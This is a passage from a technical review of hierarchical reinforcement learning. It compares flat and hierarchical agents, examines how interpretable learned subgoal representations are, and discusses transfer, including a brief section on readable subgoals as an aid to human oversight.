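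### Flat agents with better experience

To test the training hypotheses, Nachum, Tang and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. Each agent collected its own experience, but 30% of the shadow agent's training data came from HIRO. The shadow agent did about as well as HIRO on every task except Maze, where it was slightly worse. If subgoals made values easier to learn, HIRO should have stayed ahead. The shadow agent needed multi-step updates to reach this performance, and three steps worked best.

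Two further agents had to find good experience by themselves:

- *Explore & Exploit* has two flat policies. One maximises the task reward, and the other practises reaching random positions. Every few steps, the agent picks the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.
- *Switching Ensemble* has five flat policies that all maximise the task reward. Every few steps, the agent picks one at random.

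These agents matched the hierarchical ones in six of the eight combinations of agent and task. Explore & Exploit did worse on the maze version of the block task, and Switching Ensemble did worse on Push. Switching policies at every step was almost always worse than keeping one for longer.

Nachum, Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks comes from exploration. They found that high-level actions lasting several steps help training only because they allow multi-step updates, and that making those actions more meaningful has a negligible effect on training. The experiments don't measure how much each cause contributes, so "most" is a judgement based on which agents performed about as well as the hierarchical ones.

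The successful flat agents also use much of what hierarchical agents do. They commit to one behaviour for several steps, and Explore & Exploit practises reaching targets in a space that people chose. However, they have no higher level that learns what to choose. The results therefore suggest that this learned higher level was unnecessary on these tasks, but they support exploring over longer stretches of time. HIRO and both flat alternatives also did worse when their policies shared one network instead of using separate ones.

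The study covers four tasks with the same simulated robot, and Nachum, Tang and colleagues point out that it doesn't test transfer or other kinds of hierarchy.

### Options that slow learning

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, had already questioned the benefits of options in the four-rooms task, which seems well suited to them. Researchers often let an agent learn for a while and then trained options by replaying its stored experience. After 20 episodes, Jong and colleagues gave one agent the doorways as subgoals and trained its options by replay. A second agent used the same number of replay updates to improve its ordinary Q-values. Both improved equally over plain Q-learning, so replay could account for the whole gain.

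In another test, an agent started its first episode with perfect options for walking to each of the four doorways, and it could use them almost anywhere. It did worse than plain Q-learning. The goal was at least five steps from any doorway. Until the agent first found the goal, every choice looked equally good, so from a doorway it had only about a 4% chance of picking five single moves in a row instead of options. Machado and colleagues later found the same problem with doorway options.

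Sutton and colleagues' hallway options had helped in a similar building, but each worked only within one room. This restriction may partly explain the different results, because Jong and colleagues' options did help when the agent couldn't use them in the room containing the goal. They also helped when the agent received them only after 20 episodes.

The agent can avoid wandering at random by starting with a high value estimate for every choice, which leads it to keep trying whatever it has tried least. With this method, options made no difference, even when one led straight to the goal, because the agent still had to rule out all the alternatives. Options became useful again when they replaced single moves outside the goal's room, because the agent then had to learn about only the doorways and one room instead of all 104 cells.

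### When skills should help

Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, developed a theory for deterministic tasks where only reaching the goal earns a reward. They define two measures of difficulty, each averaged over a distribution $p$ of the states that the agent should learn to solve:

$$J_{\text{learn}} = |A|\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\left[d(s)\right], \qquad J_{\text{explore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\left[-\log_2 q(s)\right]$$

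Here $|A|$ is the number of choices available to the agent at each decision, $d(s)$ is the number of decisions in the shortest solution from state $s$, and $q(s)$ is the probability of reaching the goal from $s$ by choosing at random. The learning measure is a product because reward travels back one decision at a time, and each time the agent has to try every available choice.

Take the diver's task with $N = 10$, leaving out the penalties. The table shows what happens if she gets one extra skill:

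| Menu | Shortest solution | Learning difficulty | Chance of success at random | Exploration difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 10 choices | 20 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Left, right, five steps right | 2 choices | 6 | about 1 in 8 | 3.1 |
| Left, right, five steps left | 10 choices | 30 | 1 in 59,049 | 15.8 |

The useful skill makes both problems much easier, and the useless one makes both harder.

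Now suppose there are 1,024 grids, each with a different correct sequence of ten moves. A skill for "four left, then one right" saves four choices wherever that pattern occurs. This shortens the average solution from 10 choices to 9.25, but each choice is now among three alternatives instead of two, so the learning difficulty rises from 20 to 27.75.

Li and colleagues measure this lack of shared patterns as *incompressibility*. It is close to 0 when the solutions have a lot in common and close to 1 when they look like random sequences. They proved a limit on what *macros*, or fixed sequences of actions, can do in tasks where no sequence solves more than one state. If macros increase the number of choices from $n$ to $n'$ and the incompressibility is $I$, then

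$$\frac{J_{\text{learn}}\text{ with macros}}{J_{\text{learn}}\text{ without}} \;\ge\; \frac{n' \log n}{n \log n'}\; I$$

For an agent with four actions that gains four macros, the fraction is 4/3. If $I$ is above 0.75, learning gets harder no matter which macros the designer picks.

The corresponding bound for exploration is $I$, with no penalty for adding more skills. Li and colleagues conclude that skills help more with exploration than with learning from existing experience, which agrees with the 2019 experiments. They also construct tasks in which any macro makes exploration harder. Options that react to the state can do more than macros, because one option can solve a task from many different states.

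Li and colleagues tested the idea with options from an existing discovery method. In a simple grid world with an incompressibility of 0, options cut the experience an agent needed to less than 0.01% of the original amount. They cut it to 64% in the 8-puzzle, which has an incompressibility of 0.52, and to 73% in a small Rubik's cube, which has an incompressibility of 0.81. Runs in which options didn't help were counted as 100%, so these figures leave out any harm options did.

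### Flat agents on Montezuma's Revenge

If hierarchy mainly improves exploration, a flat agent with a good exploration method should be able to compete with it. In October 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tested such an agent on Montezuma's Revenge. Their method uses two neural networks. The first, $f$, has random weights that never change. The second, $\hat f$, learns to predict the first one's output for each screen $x$ the agent sees. The agent receives a bonus equal to the prediction error:

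$$\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees more screens like them. The correct output for each screen is fixed, so randomness in the game doesn't create a permanent bonus. By contrast, an agent that gets a bonus for failing to predict the next screen could get stuck watching random static on a television.

With the bonus alone and no access to the score, the agent consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. With both rewards, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, it was the first to beat average human performance on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But the flat agent needed a lot of experience, with most runs lasting 1.97 billion frames.

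Burda and colleagues also found that a higher discount factor for the game's own reward improved their flat agent. This strengthens the doubt about FuN's comparison on the same game, where FuN's manager had a higher discount factor than the flat baseline.

In January 2019, Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber introduced Go-Explore, which remembers the places it has reached, returns to one and explores from there. It averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore has no learned higher level, but returning to a chosen place before exploring resembles setting a subgoal. Unlike most agents, it also had the advantage of being able to return to a place by restoring a saved state of the game.

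Li and colleagues point out that Agent57, which surpassed human-level performance on all the standard Atari games in 2020, did not use skills. Options therefore aren't necessary for exploring these games, though Wayfarer's comparison with and without options suggests that they can help.

### Gains without exploration

Exploration can't be the only benefit of hierarchy. In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset, so flat and hierarchical agents have the same experience. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) notes that hierarchical agents often do better even in this setting.

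Their main example is HIQL, a 2023 method that learns one value function with one-step updates and derives two policies from it. The higher level picks a state to reach $k$ steps from now, and the lower level picks actions to get there. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes both levels as imitating the dataset but giving more weight to choices with a higher advantage.

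The table shows success rates on some tasks from OGBench, an offline benchmark in which an agent has to reach given goals. GCIVL is the closest flat counterpart to HIQL because it learns values in the same way. SAW is Zhou and Kao's own flat agent.

| Task | GCIVL (flat) | Best of five flat baselines | HIQL (hierarchical) | SAW (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 16% | 65% | 73% |
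| Humanoid, giant maze | 0% | 3% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 36% | 40% | 6% | 40% |
| Robot arm, drawers and buttons | 42% | 51% | 38% | 63% |
| Ant, giant maze, from images | 1% | 47% | 6% | 10% |
| Robot arm, one cube, from images | 60% | 60% | 89% | 88% |

HIQL performs far better than the flat baselines in the first two mazes but far worse on the two-cube task, so hierarchy does not reliably help in offline learning either.

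HIQL may succeed in mazes because subgoals make differences in value easier to detect. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Being 10 steps from the goal is worth 0.90 more than being 11 steps away, but being 500 steps away is worth only 0.0066 more than being 501 steps away. A small error in the value estimates can hide the second difference. HIQL's lower level compares actions by their effect on reaching a nearby subgoal, where the differences are large. Its higher level compares states many steps apart, which differ more in value than adjacent states do. For example, getting 25 steps closer to a goal 500 steps away is worth about 0.19.

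Zhou and Kao tested this explanation by training a flat policy that judged each action by whether it helped reach a subgoal. The policy succeeded 55% of the time on a large ant maze, compared with 16% for GCIVL and 90% for a version of HIQL. Clearer values seem to explain only part of the gain. Zhou and Kao attribute the rest to the data. A recorded action is usually a good way to reach a state the agent visited soon afterwards, but good examples for any particular distant goal are rare. HIQL's lower level trains only on nearby targets, so it has many good examples.

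### Subgoals used only in training

SAW uses the same advantage to train a flat policy. It first trains a helper policy $\pi_{\text{sub}}$ to reach nearby states. It then trains a flat policy $\pi$ for distant goals by maximising the average of

$$e^{\alpha A(s,a,g)}\log \pi(a \mid s,g) \;-\; e^{\beta A(s,w,g)}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,g)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sub}}(\cdot \mid s,w)\big)$$

The first part trains the flat policy to imitate recorded actions that bring the agent closer to the goal $g$. In the second, $w$ is a state from slightly later in the same recording, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. If reaching $w$ would be good progress towards $g$, the flat policy learns to act as the helper would to reach $w$. After training, the agent needs neither the helper nor subgoals. SAW matched or beat HIQL on most of the tasks Zhou and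 Kao tried, so HIQL's advantage there didn't depend on having a hierarchy when the agent acts.

Copying the actions for a nearby subgoal can backfire if the subgoal says too little about how to arrive. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, give the example of a hopping robot whose subgoals specify only its position. An agent trained to act as if it were heading for the halfway point leaps towards the goal and falls over. In their own method, LG-AC, a planner lists intermediate goals during training, and the critic adds up the value of reaching each one:

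$$\sum_{g_r \in \text{plan}} Q(s, g_r, g, a)$$

The policy is given only the final goal $g$ but learns to choose actions that make this sum large. Training therefore favors reaching the first subgoal in a way that leaves the later ones achievable. Over five tasks with 30 runs each, LG-AC had the best average success rate. A flat agent without a planner failed at distant goals in all but the easiest task. But Serris and colleagues wrote the planner by hand, and none of the agents they tested used subgoals when acting, so their results can't show whether a hierarchical agent would have done better.

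*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares giving subgoals only to the critic with giving them to both the policy and the critic. It divides tasks such as loading a dishwasher into subgoals specified in advance, and its critic learns a separate value for each subgoal from every step. The policy receives only the state as input and is trained to maximise a weighted sum of the values of unfinished subgoals. In the hierarchical baseline, both the policy and the critic also receive the next subgoal. All agents started from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. Only VADAR mastered the dishwasher task, and on another kitchen task its success rate was almost twice that of the best alternative. On some shorter tasks, the methods did about equally well.

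Further tests suggest that VADAR's advantage comes from its critic and its attention to later subgoals. Saxena and colleagues gave the hierarchical agent both on only one task, and there it came close to VADAR. They also froze a policy that had learned from demonstrations, had it propose four actions at a time and let a critic pick one. On a tea-making task, the frozen policy alone succeeded 23% of the time. A critic trained only on the final reward left this unchanged, but VADAR's critic raised it to 55%. Both critics learned from the same data, so better exploration can't explain the difference. In this test, though, VADAR still required information about which subgoals the robot had completed when it acted.

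The baseline follows its subgoals in a fixed order, so these results provide little evidence about a higher level that learns which subgoal to choose. With VADAR, someone must still define the subgoals, but they are needed only during training, so a robot can act without a slow model that checks its progress.

The best evidence for keeping a hierarchy when the agent acts comes from large offline tests by Park and colleagues. They distinguish the problem of propagating value through many updates from that of learning a policy complex enough to produce the right action for every distant goal. Multi-step updates help with the first problem and subgoals with the second. In one comparison, both agents only imitated the data, without learning values. The agent with a two-level policy still performed significantly better on some tasks, so neither exploration nor faster credit assignment can explain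 that gain.

Their own method, SHARSA, addresses both problems. Its higher level proposes several subgoals like those in the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It learns these values with multi-step updates. The lower level imitates actions that led to similar subgoals. SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, including the hardest, which has eight cubes. Park and colleagues didn't test SAW, and Zhou and Kao tried at most three cubes, with much less data. With three cubes, no method succeeded more than 4% of the time when given the state directly, or more than 21% when learning from images. It therefore remains open whether a flat policy trained with subgoals could handle eight.

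## What does a learned subgoal vector mean, and can a person read it?

People wrote the list of goals for h-DQN, so its goals have names. The manager in FeUdal Networks (FuN) outputs vectors in a space that the agent learns, and nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers. Training makes such a space useful for control but doesn't reward making it readable to people.

### What a subgoal space must preserve

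A function $f$ turns each state into a list of numbers, and the lower level earns more reward the closer the current state's list is to the subgoal. Suppose $f$ keeps only an ant robot's east–west position. Steps north and south then leave $f$ unchanged, so no subgoal can reward one over the other. If the target lies to the north, the agent may never reach it, however well both levels learn.

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on the return an agent can lose in this way. They compare the best higher level that has to use subgoals with one that can call up any behaviour lasting $c$ steps. Suppose that for every state and every such behaviour, some subgoal makes the lower level do nearly the same thing. "Nearly" means that the probability of ending up in any given set of states differs by at most $\delta$,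 averaged over the $c$ steps with most of the weight on the last. Their bound then simplifies to

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^c)}\; R_{\max}\;\delta$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, ignoring its sign. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c = 10$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the factor in front of $\delta$ is about 2,071. A mismatch of 0.01 therefore costs the agent at most about 21. Returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no agent can lose more than 200, and the bound is uninformative once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.097.

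To turn this into a training objective, they add a second network that takes the current state and the next $c$ actions and predicts a point $\hat z$ in the subgoal space. For each state $s_{t+k}$ that the agent then reaches, the two networks minimise

$$D\big(f(s_{t+k}),\hat z\big) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s}\left[e^{-D(f(\tilde s),\,\hat z)}\right]$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $\tilde s$ is a random state from the replay buffer. The first term pulls the reached state towards the prediction, and the second pushes random states away from it. If $f$ sent every state to the same point, both terms would be 0. If the prediction is exact and random states lie at a distance of 3 from it, the total is −3, which is better.

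The theorem requires a close match for every state and every behaviour, whereas training only lowers the average error on stored experience. The theorem also assumes a lower-level reward slightly different from the usual distance to the subgoal. The bound therefore supports the choice of objective but doesn't guarantee the performance of a particular trained agent.

The experiments give more direct evidence. Nachum, Gu and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps on ant tasks like those in the HIRO paper, where a learned representation had scored close to zero. In some versions, a 5-by-5-pixel top-down image replaced the ant's coordinates. Except on simple tasks with a point-shaped robot, only their method performed nearly as well as an agent whose subgoals were the ant's true coordinates. Most of the alternatives, which included a standard image compressor and a representation trained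 on the task reward, made no progress.

They also froze a trained policy, learned a two-number representation from its experience and plotted it. The plot followed the U-shaped corridor, even when the agent saw only images. A person can read the plot as a floor plan, but this is partly because the task is a maze and the representation has two dimensions.

In another task, the ant had to push a small block through a corridor. Nachum, Gu and colleagues took four moments from a successful attempt, changed either the ant's or the block's coordinates in the observation, and measured how much the representation changed. Changing the block's coordinates had a much larger effect, except near the start, where both mattered. This is a better test of meaning than the floor plan, because it shows which inputs the representation depends on.

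### Knowing the distance but not the direction

A representation can be enough to judge progress but not enough to choose an action. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that can step left or right along a line. The value of a state depends only on its distance from the goal, so a vector containing just that distance is enough to predict values perfectly. But the vector is the same whether the goal is one step to the left or one step to the right, so the lower level has to guess which way to move.

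They measure the missing information as

$$\Delta_A = I(A;\, G \mid S, Z)$$

$\Delta_A$ measures how much information the full goal $G$ adds about the best action $A$ once the state $S$ and the subgoal vector $Z$ are known. If it is zero, the representation is *action-sufficient*. On the line, with both goals equally likely, it is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Hyeon and colleagues prove that the lower level's prediction error is the sum of $\Delta_A$ and a part that training can remove, so more training can't compensate for a poor representation.

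To calculate the quantities exactly, they built a 4 by 4 grid in which an agent carries a red and a blue cube to given squares. The table compares four representations:

| What the subgoal vector contains | Action information missing | Value information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Directions and distances | 0 | 0 |
| Directions only | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
| Distances only | 0.08 | 0 |
| The value only | 0.23 | 0 |

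Hyeon and colleagues then generated 2,000 more representations at random. The agents' success rate depended much more on the missing action information than on the missing value information.

The same problem affects HIQL, the offline agent that did well in mazes but badly with cubes, because its subgoal vectors come from its value function. Hyeon and colleagues gave the lower level perfect subgoals from a planner, so a bad higher level couldn't be to blame. It still did poorly on the cube tasks, although the value function correctly ranked states along the best route in most cases. Their remedy is to train the representation together with the lower level's policy, so that it keeps whatever helps to predict actions. The table shows success rates for the full agent:

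| Robot-arm task | Subgoals from the value function | Subgoals from the policy | Better of two flat agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% | 69% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% | 30% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% | 1% |
| Drawers and buttons | 56% | 78% | 54% |
| Cubes, from images | 5% | 53% | 13% |
| Drawers and buttons, from images | 23% | 53% | 36% |

The change helped everywhere, but with two cubes a flat agent was still far ahead.

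A good subgoal space has to give the lower level enough information while staying simple enough for the higher level. With three cubes, an agent that used complete raw states as subgoals succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 41% for the policy-based representation. A raw state contains everything the lower level needs, but Hyeon and colleagues argue that its irrelevant details make it hard for the higher level to predict.

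### Different numbers, same behaviour

Neither theory determines which number stands for what. Suppose FuN's latent state has two numbers, and someone swaps their order. They also swap the corresponding weights wherever the manager takes in the latent state, outputs a subgoal or passes it through the matrix $\phi$. The agent then chooses every action with exactly the same probability as before, but its subgoal vectors look different:

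| | Original network | Reordered network |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the latent state | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Manager's subgoal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of the two | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score of the vector (1, 0) for this change | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the first number tracked rightward movement and the second upward movement in the original worker, (1, 0) meant "go right" there but means "go up" in the reordered worker. The intrinsic reward and the updates are also the same apart from the order, so the two networks would stay equivalent if training continued on the same experience.

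Ten numbers in a latent state can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and nothing in training makes two runs with different random starting weights use the same order. A label for the seventh number in one network therefore doesn't apply to the seventh number in another. HIRO's raw-state subgoals avoid this problem because the environment determines which number is the ant's horizontal position.

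A person can find out by experiment what a vector does in a trained FuN network that no longer changes, so the argument doesn't show that the vectors are meaningless. But a vector's meaning comes from the network around it, so a person can't read that meaning from the numbers alone.

A correct label can become outdated during training because the layer that computes the latent state keeps learning. A number that tracks a submarine's depth early on might later track its oxygen supply, and the vector (1, 0) would then represent a different subgoal.

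Different vectors can also have the same effect. FuN's worker receives only the shorter vector that $\phi$ produces from the subgoals. If $\phi$ simply added two numbers, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both become 1, and the worker would receive the same input. A log of the manager's vectors would show a change from one to the other, even though it made no difference to the next action.

Conversely, one vector can represent many goals. For the agent on the line, "the goal is to the right" is action-sufficient whether the goal is one step away or a thousand. A person who understood the vector could predict the next step but not the destination. If the representation also depends on the current state, as it does in Hyeon and colleagues' method, a reader needs to know that state to interpret the vector.

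A designer could require every goal to have its own vector, but such a vector would keep every irrelevant detail, which is the problem with raw states. Hyeon and colleagues show that different goals must have different vectors if each vector depends only on the goal and preserves every value exactly. In their setting, the value is 0 only when the agent is at the goal. If two goals had the same vector, they would have the same value from every state, including the first goal itself. The value there is 0, so the second goal must be the same state.

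### Pictures of FuN's subgoals

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* presents three kinds of picture as evidence that the agent's subgoals are meaningful. One is a bar chart for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. At each time step, Vezhnevets and colleagues searched the later frames for the one whose change in latent state best matched the direction of the manager's subgoal. The height of each bar shows how often the search picked that frame. The tall bars were at useful places on the way to the key, including two close to the ladder and key that h-DQN uses as subgoals.

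This method always selects a frame, even when none matches well. If three later frames score 0.05, 0.02 and −0.1, it selects the one with 0.05, although that frame is almost at right angles to the subgoal. A frame with an unusual latent state could also be selected for many different subgoals. The chart also doesn't show that the subgoals caused the agent to go to these places. The worker also received the game's reward, which gave it an incentive to go to the key whatever subgoal the manager set.

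The pictures for Seaquest are stronger evidence because they come from an intervention. Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded the manager's subgoals during play, picked one at random and gave it to the worker for a whole episode. They then averaged the frames, keeping only the submarine, to make a heat map of where it went. Different subgoals sent the submarine to different areas, and one made it swim up for air. In the water maze, they similarly fixed a subgoal for 200 steps and plotted the agent's path.

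These tests show that the vectors influence the worker, but not what happens in normal play, where the subgoal changes at every step. A heat map also doesn't show the purpose of the behaviour, since a submarine near the surface may be getting air or avoiding enemies. A few maps can't establish how many of the manager's subgoals produce distinct behaviour or whether the same subgoal has the same effect in a new situation.

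*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) uses similar pictures for planning problems on networks. One subgoal directs the lower level to the best-connected nodes, and another directs it to a dense local group. According to the paper, these are still learned abstractions, not a vocabulary that people designed.

### Reading a goal and changing it

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically whether a goal can be read from a network's internal numbers, and then whether changing those numbers changes the behaviour. They trained networks to predict the next action of agents that visit coloured locations in a certain order, using data that contained neither rewards nor the agents' goals.

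For the grid-world version, a *linear probe*, which is a simple classifier, learned to estimate the agent's current goal from the activations $e$ in one layer. The probe gave the correct goal a higher probability as the agent's movements revealed it. Probing worked well on layers from the middle of the network to the last.

To change the goal, they trained a matrix $U$ for each location and added its effect to the activations:

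$$e \leftarrow e + U e$$

Switching on the matrices in the right order gave the network a high success rate on longer tasks with orders it had never seen. This worked best in the middle of the network, although the probe could still read the goal near the end, so a place where people can read a goal is not necessarily a good place to change it. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network turns a long-term goal into an individual action over several layers.

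The probe and these matrices needed labels for the goals, so people had to know in advance which goals to look for. Kobayashi and colleagues also trained another network to find goal-directed controllers without labels, but a person would still have to work out what each one does. Their results show what stronger evidence would look like, but they come from networks trained to imitate navigating agents, so they don't establish how readable FuN's subgoals are.

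### Subgoals in the raw state

The simplest way to make a subgoal readable, as in "move 4 metres forward", is to use quantities people already understand. But HIRO's subgoals also include the ant's leg angles, and few people could picture its posture from a list of angles.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Connectivity to Rewards*, point out that choosing subgoals from the whole state space can be harder for the higher level than choosing primitive actions is for a flat agent. They also criticise the usual practice of rewarding the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the subgoal, because a target one metre away may be behind a wall, and a robot that can drop into a pit may be unable to climb out. A person can read the subgoal in both cases, but it gives a poor idea of what the robot can do.

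Their method, G2QDR, records which states the agent has reached from which others. It adds a link from each of the last few states to the current one, with a weight of $w^{-p}$ for a state $w$ steps earlier. With $p = 1$, the link from the previous state has a weight of 1, and the link from the state four steps earlier has a weight of 0.25. The links have a direction, so falling into a pit doesn't create a link back out. A neural network learns to predict these weights for new pairs of states, and both levels receive extra reward for well-connected subgoals. Zhang and colleagues added G2QDR to HIRO, HRAC and two other agents, and it generally raised their success rates but required more computation. The subgoals stay as readable as before, and the extra reward encourages the higher level to choose ones that the lower level can reach.

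### Subgoals as images

An agent can also use learned vectors and translate them into pictures for people. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, an agent that learns a model of its environment from images. The model summarises the recent past in a vector of 1,024 numbers and learns to reconstruct the current image from it.

The manager would find it hard to choose 1,024 numbers, so it picks a short code with eight positions and eight options for each. That still allows $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, codes. One network turns the code into a subgoal $g$ of 1,024 numbers, and the worker then has eight steps to get closer to it. If $s$ is the vector for the worker's new state, the reward is

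$$r = \frac{g \cdot s}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max(|g|,|s|)$$

For example, if $g$ is (6, 8) and $s$ is (3, 4), the reward is 50/100 = 0.5. FuN's cosine similarity would be 1.

Hafner and colleagues visualize a subgoal $g$ by feeding it to the part of the model that reconstructs images. When an ant robot navigated a maze using its own camera, the images showed a purple wall, then the reward object, and then the wall behind it. In Crafter, the images showed more wood in the inventory and, as night fell, a cave or small island where the agent could hide from monsters.

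Director's readable subgoals didn't prevent it from performing well. It learned to solve all four ant mazes, while the flat agent it was based on solved only the smallest. Director took 20% more computation time than the flat agent. Turning its subgoals into pictures requires no extra network, because its model already learns to reconstruct images.

The pictures have several limitations, though. A still image can't show speed, so a subgoal for a walking robot appears as a forward-leaning pose, although Hafner and colleagues think the subgoal probably also includes high speed. In Pong, the picture may show only a higher score, which reveals the manager's goal but not how the worker will reach it. The manager can also choose targets much further away than eight steps, so the picture isn't a forecast of the next few moments.

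A picture also has to show something everywhere, even where the manager has no preference. In one 3D game, the worker reached the balloons in the picture regardless of the wall textures, but a viewer who took the whole image literally would have expected the walls to match too. Hafner and colleagues suggest that future subgoals could specify only the parts of the state that matter. Another risk is that a separate network used to draw the picture may produce nearly the same image for two vectors that the worker treats differently.

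The link between picture and behaviour is tighter in Director than in FuN because Director's standard worker learns only from reaching subgoals. Hafner and colleagues also trained a version whose worker received the task reward, and it caught up with the flat agent on standard tasks where the original had lagged. But a worker trained on task reward may do things that the subgoal doesn't specify, so the pictures are probably a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

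### Skills in words and code

HERAKLES expressed subgoals in words for a language model to choose from. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) used language to create the skills as well, for an agent that plays NetHack, a long and complex dungeon game. They described five skills, including the Descender, which looks for stairs down, and the Merchant, which looks for shopkeepers and trades with them.

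A language model compares pairs of game situations and judges which better fits a skill's description. The system learns a reward function for the skill from these judgements. If one situation has a reward 2 points higher than another, the function predicts that the language model will prefer the higher-reward situation 88% of the time. A second language model writes Python code for when each skill may start and stop. One neural network then learns all five skills by reinforcement learning, with an extra input that identifies the current skill.

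When a user describes a task, the language model writes a program that chooses among the skills, and the agent runs it without more training. The table shows how often three agents reached certain places in the game:

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Language model picks every action | Flat agent trained on task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 0% | 0% |
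| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif succeeded between 7% and 25% of the time on three multi-stage tasks, such as finding the mines, eating there when hungry and then reaching Delphi. The named skills were much more effective than the alternatives, but the agent usually failed at the task its readable program was written to complete. We can't tell from the success rates whether the program was wrong, a skill didn't match its description or a monster killed the player.

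An experiment on how to train the skills shows more clearly that a skill's name may not match its behaviour. When Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues trained each skill in separate episodes, most of the skills failed to learn to maximise their own rewards. The Merchant, for example, can't practise trading until the agent has survived long enough to find a shop. A program that calls the "Merchant" skill would read the same however badly the skill had been trained.

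This approach automates the reward functions and the code, but people still choose the skills, describe when they start and stop, and suggest how to alternate them in training. The descriptions also depend on the information the language model receives. Game messages alone were not enough, so the researchers added details such as the dungeon level and the player's experience.

### Does a readable subgoal predict behaviour?

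*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies hierarchical policies as inherently understandable when their subgoals are described in language. That is a fair description of the commands, but whether they help a person predict the agent's behavior has to be tested and depends on the lower-level policy.

Suppose a robot carries out each readable subgoal correctly 90% of the time, and its failures are independent. A log of ten subgoals then describes the whole run accurately only about 35% of the time, and it is just as clear when it is wrong. Srivastava and Jerath's S3 learns to predict where an agent might end up after each subgoal, and a reader could use those predictions to judge how far to trust the log.

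A direct test would show people the current state and the subgoal and ask them to predict where the agent will be a few steps later. A control group would predict from the state alone. Repeating the test with a different subgoal in the same state would show whether people can also predict the effect of changing the subgoal. Director's pictures and MaestroMotif's success rates don't measure whether people can make these predictions. FuN's Seaquest test changes the subgoal, but people interpreted the heat maps after seeing the behaviour, which is easier than predicting it.

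### The argument from alignment

In their 2025 overview of the field, Klissarov and colleagues connect readable hierarchies to *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. They expect more capable agents to make decisions with serious consequences, so people will need to understand those decisions. By reading the steps of the hierarchy, people could understand the agent's decisions and correct it.

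This requires subgoals that people can read, a lower level that follows them, and enough time to intervene. In the ant mazes, Director acts 50 times a second and chooses a new subgoal every eight steps, which would give an observer more than six pictures a second, or 375 in a one-minute episode. Only a program could monitor them in real time at that speed. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the pictures may help people investigate failures afterwards and, if a person or a program can monitor the subgoals, intervene in some situations.

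Readable subgoals also describe only the task that the higher level sets. A person who reads "Descend to the first floor" can't tell from it whether the robot will push someone aside on the stairs. A lower level that learns only from reaching its subgoal has no incentive to avoid pushing people unless the subgoal or its reward includes that requirement.

MaestroMotif is easier to correct before the agent starts to play, because a person can read and change its program. They can check the order of the skills and the conditions for switching between them. But to know what the Merchant skill will do in a shop, they still have to watch it play, because the skill is part of a neural network.

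## How far do learned subgoals and skills transfer to new tasks?

MaestroMotif could reuse the same five skills for every task a user described, since each task took place in the same game with the same character. Transfer is harder when the body or the environment changes, or when a task needs behaviour that the skills don't include. What has to stay the same depends on which part of the agent a designer wants to reuse:

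| Part to reuse | What may change | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | The task and its reward | The body, the lower level's inputs and the meaning of each subgoal |
| Higher level | The body and its primitive actions | The task, the meaning of each subgoal and roughly how far the agent gets in the time allowed |
| Subgoal space | The environment | The features that matter, and how they appear in the agent's observations |

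A lower level transfers most easily to a new goal in the environment where it was trained. In both option-critic's four-rooms test and the 1992 maze, the goal moved but the walls and available moves stayed the same.

### The coupling problem

The parts of a trained hierarchy fit each other, so a designer who replaces one may make the others useless.

A lower level can follow only subgoals expressed in the space it trained with. A manager from a different training run may use the same vector for a different command, because training doesn't fix which position in the vector stands for what. Subgoals given as words or coordinates avoid this mismatch, but the lower level must still have learned to carry them out.

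The space also covers only what the agent encountered in training. An agent that has seen only the first room of a game will still compute a latent state for a screen from the second room, but nothing in training made that state useful, and the worker has never been trained with it.

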